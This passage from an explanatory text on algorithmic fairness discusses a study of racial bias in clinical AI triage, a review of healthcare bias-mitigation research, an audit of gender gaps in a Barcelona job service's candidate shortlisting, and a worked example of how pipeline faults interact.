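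The bias presumably came from the models' training, but changing the input removed it without retraining. A remedy can therefore act somewhere other than where the bias began, as long as it acts before the bias mixes with information the system needs, or the people applying it can separate the two. Removing race from the input is harder in a hospital than in an experiment, because other details in a patient's record may reveal the patient's race.

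The effects are small and come from a small study. The models' ratings differed from the hospital's by 0.7 to 1 level on average, far more than the racial gap. All 20 combinations used the same 120 cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 20 separate studies would be. The result for agents with different versions is not quite comparable with the others, because such a team makes only one decision per patient, so Wang and colleagues compared the agents' answers within the team. The failure of the two changes at the final step is the firmer finding, at least for systems built this way.

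Evidence from working hospitals is scarcer. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* (Tseng, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies of methods for reducing bias, published between 2018 and 2024. The review rated 11 as preliminary technical evidence and five as clinical validation, and none had tested a method in real clinical use. One study had balanced its data but never compared the result with a model trained on the original data. Another used artificial brain scans in which the researchers had planted biases. That design could properly test the matching claim, because researchers could apply every remedy to every known bias.

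### An audit of a job service in Barcelona

Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, followed a working system through all its stages. Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment service, finds candidates for employers using TalentClue, a commercial search platform. When an employer sends in a vacancy, the service assigns it to an analyst, who chooses search terms. The platform returns a set of profiles, and the analyst makes a shortlist from them for the employer. The audit covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs between 2017 and 2022.

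Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. An auditor who looked only at registration and hiring would have found no gender disparity. But analysts shortlisted women and men at less even rates.

| Type of vacancy | Women | Men | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
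| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Auditors in the United States often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, so they would look more closely at the middle salary band and full-time jobs. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0 per cent of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6 per cent of those shortlisted. The data included no one aged 55 or over, although this group made up 15.6 per cent of the city's workforce.

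The audit shows at which stage women drop out, but not why. Galdón-Clavell concludes that the data aren't enough to fully separate the effects of who registered, how the platform filtered them and what the analysts decided. The service didn't record the analysts' search terms, whether they used the sex and age filters, or which profiles a search left out. The data also lacked candidates' skills and experience, so some of the gap may reflect real differences in qualifications. Nobody knows whether the missing older people never registered, were filtered out or were dropped during data cleaning.

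The reassuring figure for hiring is uncertain, because the service doesn't systematically learn what employers do with its shortlists. An audit's result can also depend on when it is done. The shortlisting gap between men and women was about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 and 1.3 in 2022.

The service could answer some of these questions by keeping better records. It could also run the same search on invented profiles that differ only in gender, much as Wang and colleagues did with patients. Any difference in the results would have to come from the platform, since the candidates' qualifications and the analyst's search terms would be identical.

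### When stages interact

Even with good records, a team can't always determine how much of a disparity each stage caused. *Fair Preprocessing* (2021) measures how individual data-preparation steps affect fairness, and has to study separately how those effects combine in the whole pipeline. Two faults can offset each other, so that repairing one makes the disparity worse. In other cases, neither repair works while the other fault remains.

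The earlier example fitted one straight line to 90 people from group A and 10 from group B. If group B's true slope is 0.7 instead of 0.8, the shared slope averages 0.97, which is 0.27 too high for group B. The table shows the expected squared error of the slope used for group B.

| | 100 people | 1,000 people, same proportions |
|---|---|---|
| One shared line | 0.27² + 1/100 = 0.083 | 0.27² + 1/1,000 = 0.074 |
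| A separate line for group B | 1/10 = 0.100 | 1/100 = 0.010 |

More data alone would cut the error by about a tenth, and a separate line alone would increase it, but the two changes together remove almost nine-tenths of it. A team that tried only one change might wrongly conclude that it had not found a source of the error. No single share of the improvement can be credited to the data, because that share depends on which change the team makes first.

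Testing changes in combination would reveal this, but the number of versions to train grows quickly with the number of suspected faults. With six, a team would have to train 21 new versions to test each change alone and in pairs, and 63 to test every combination.
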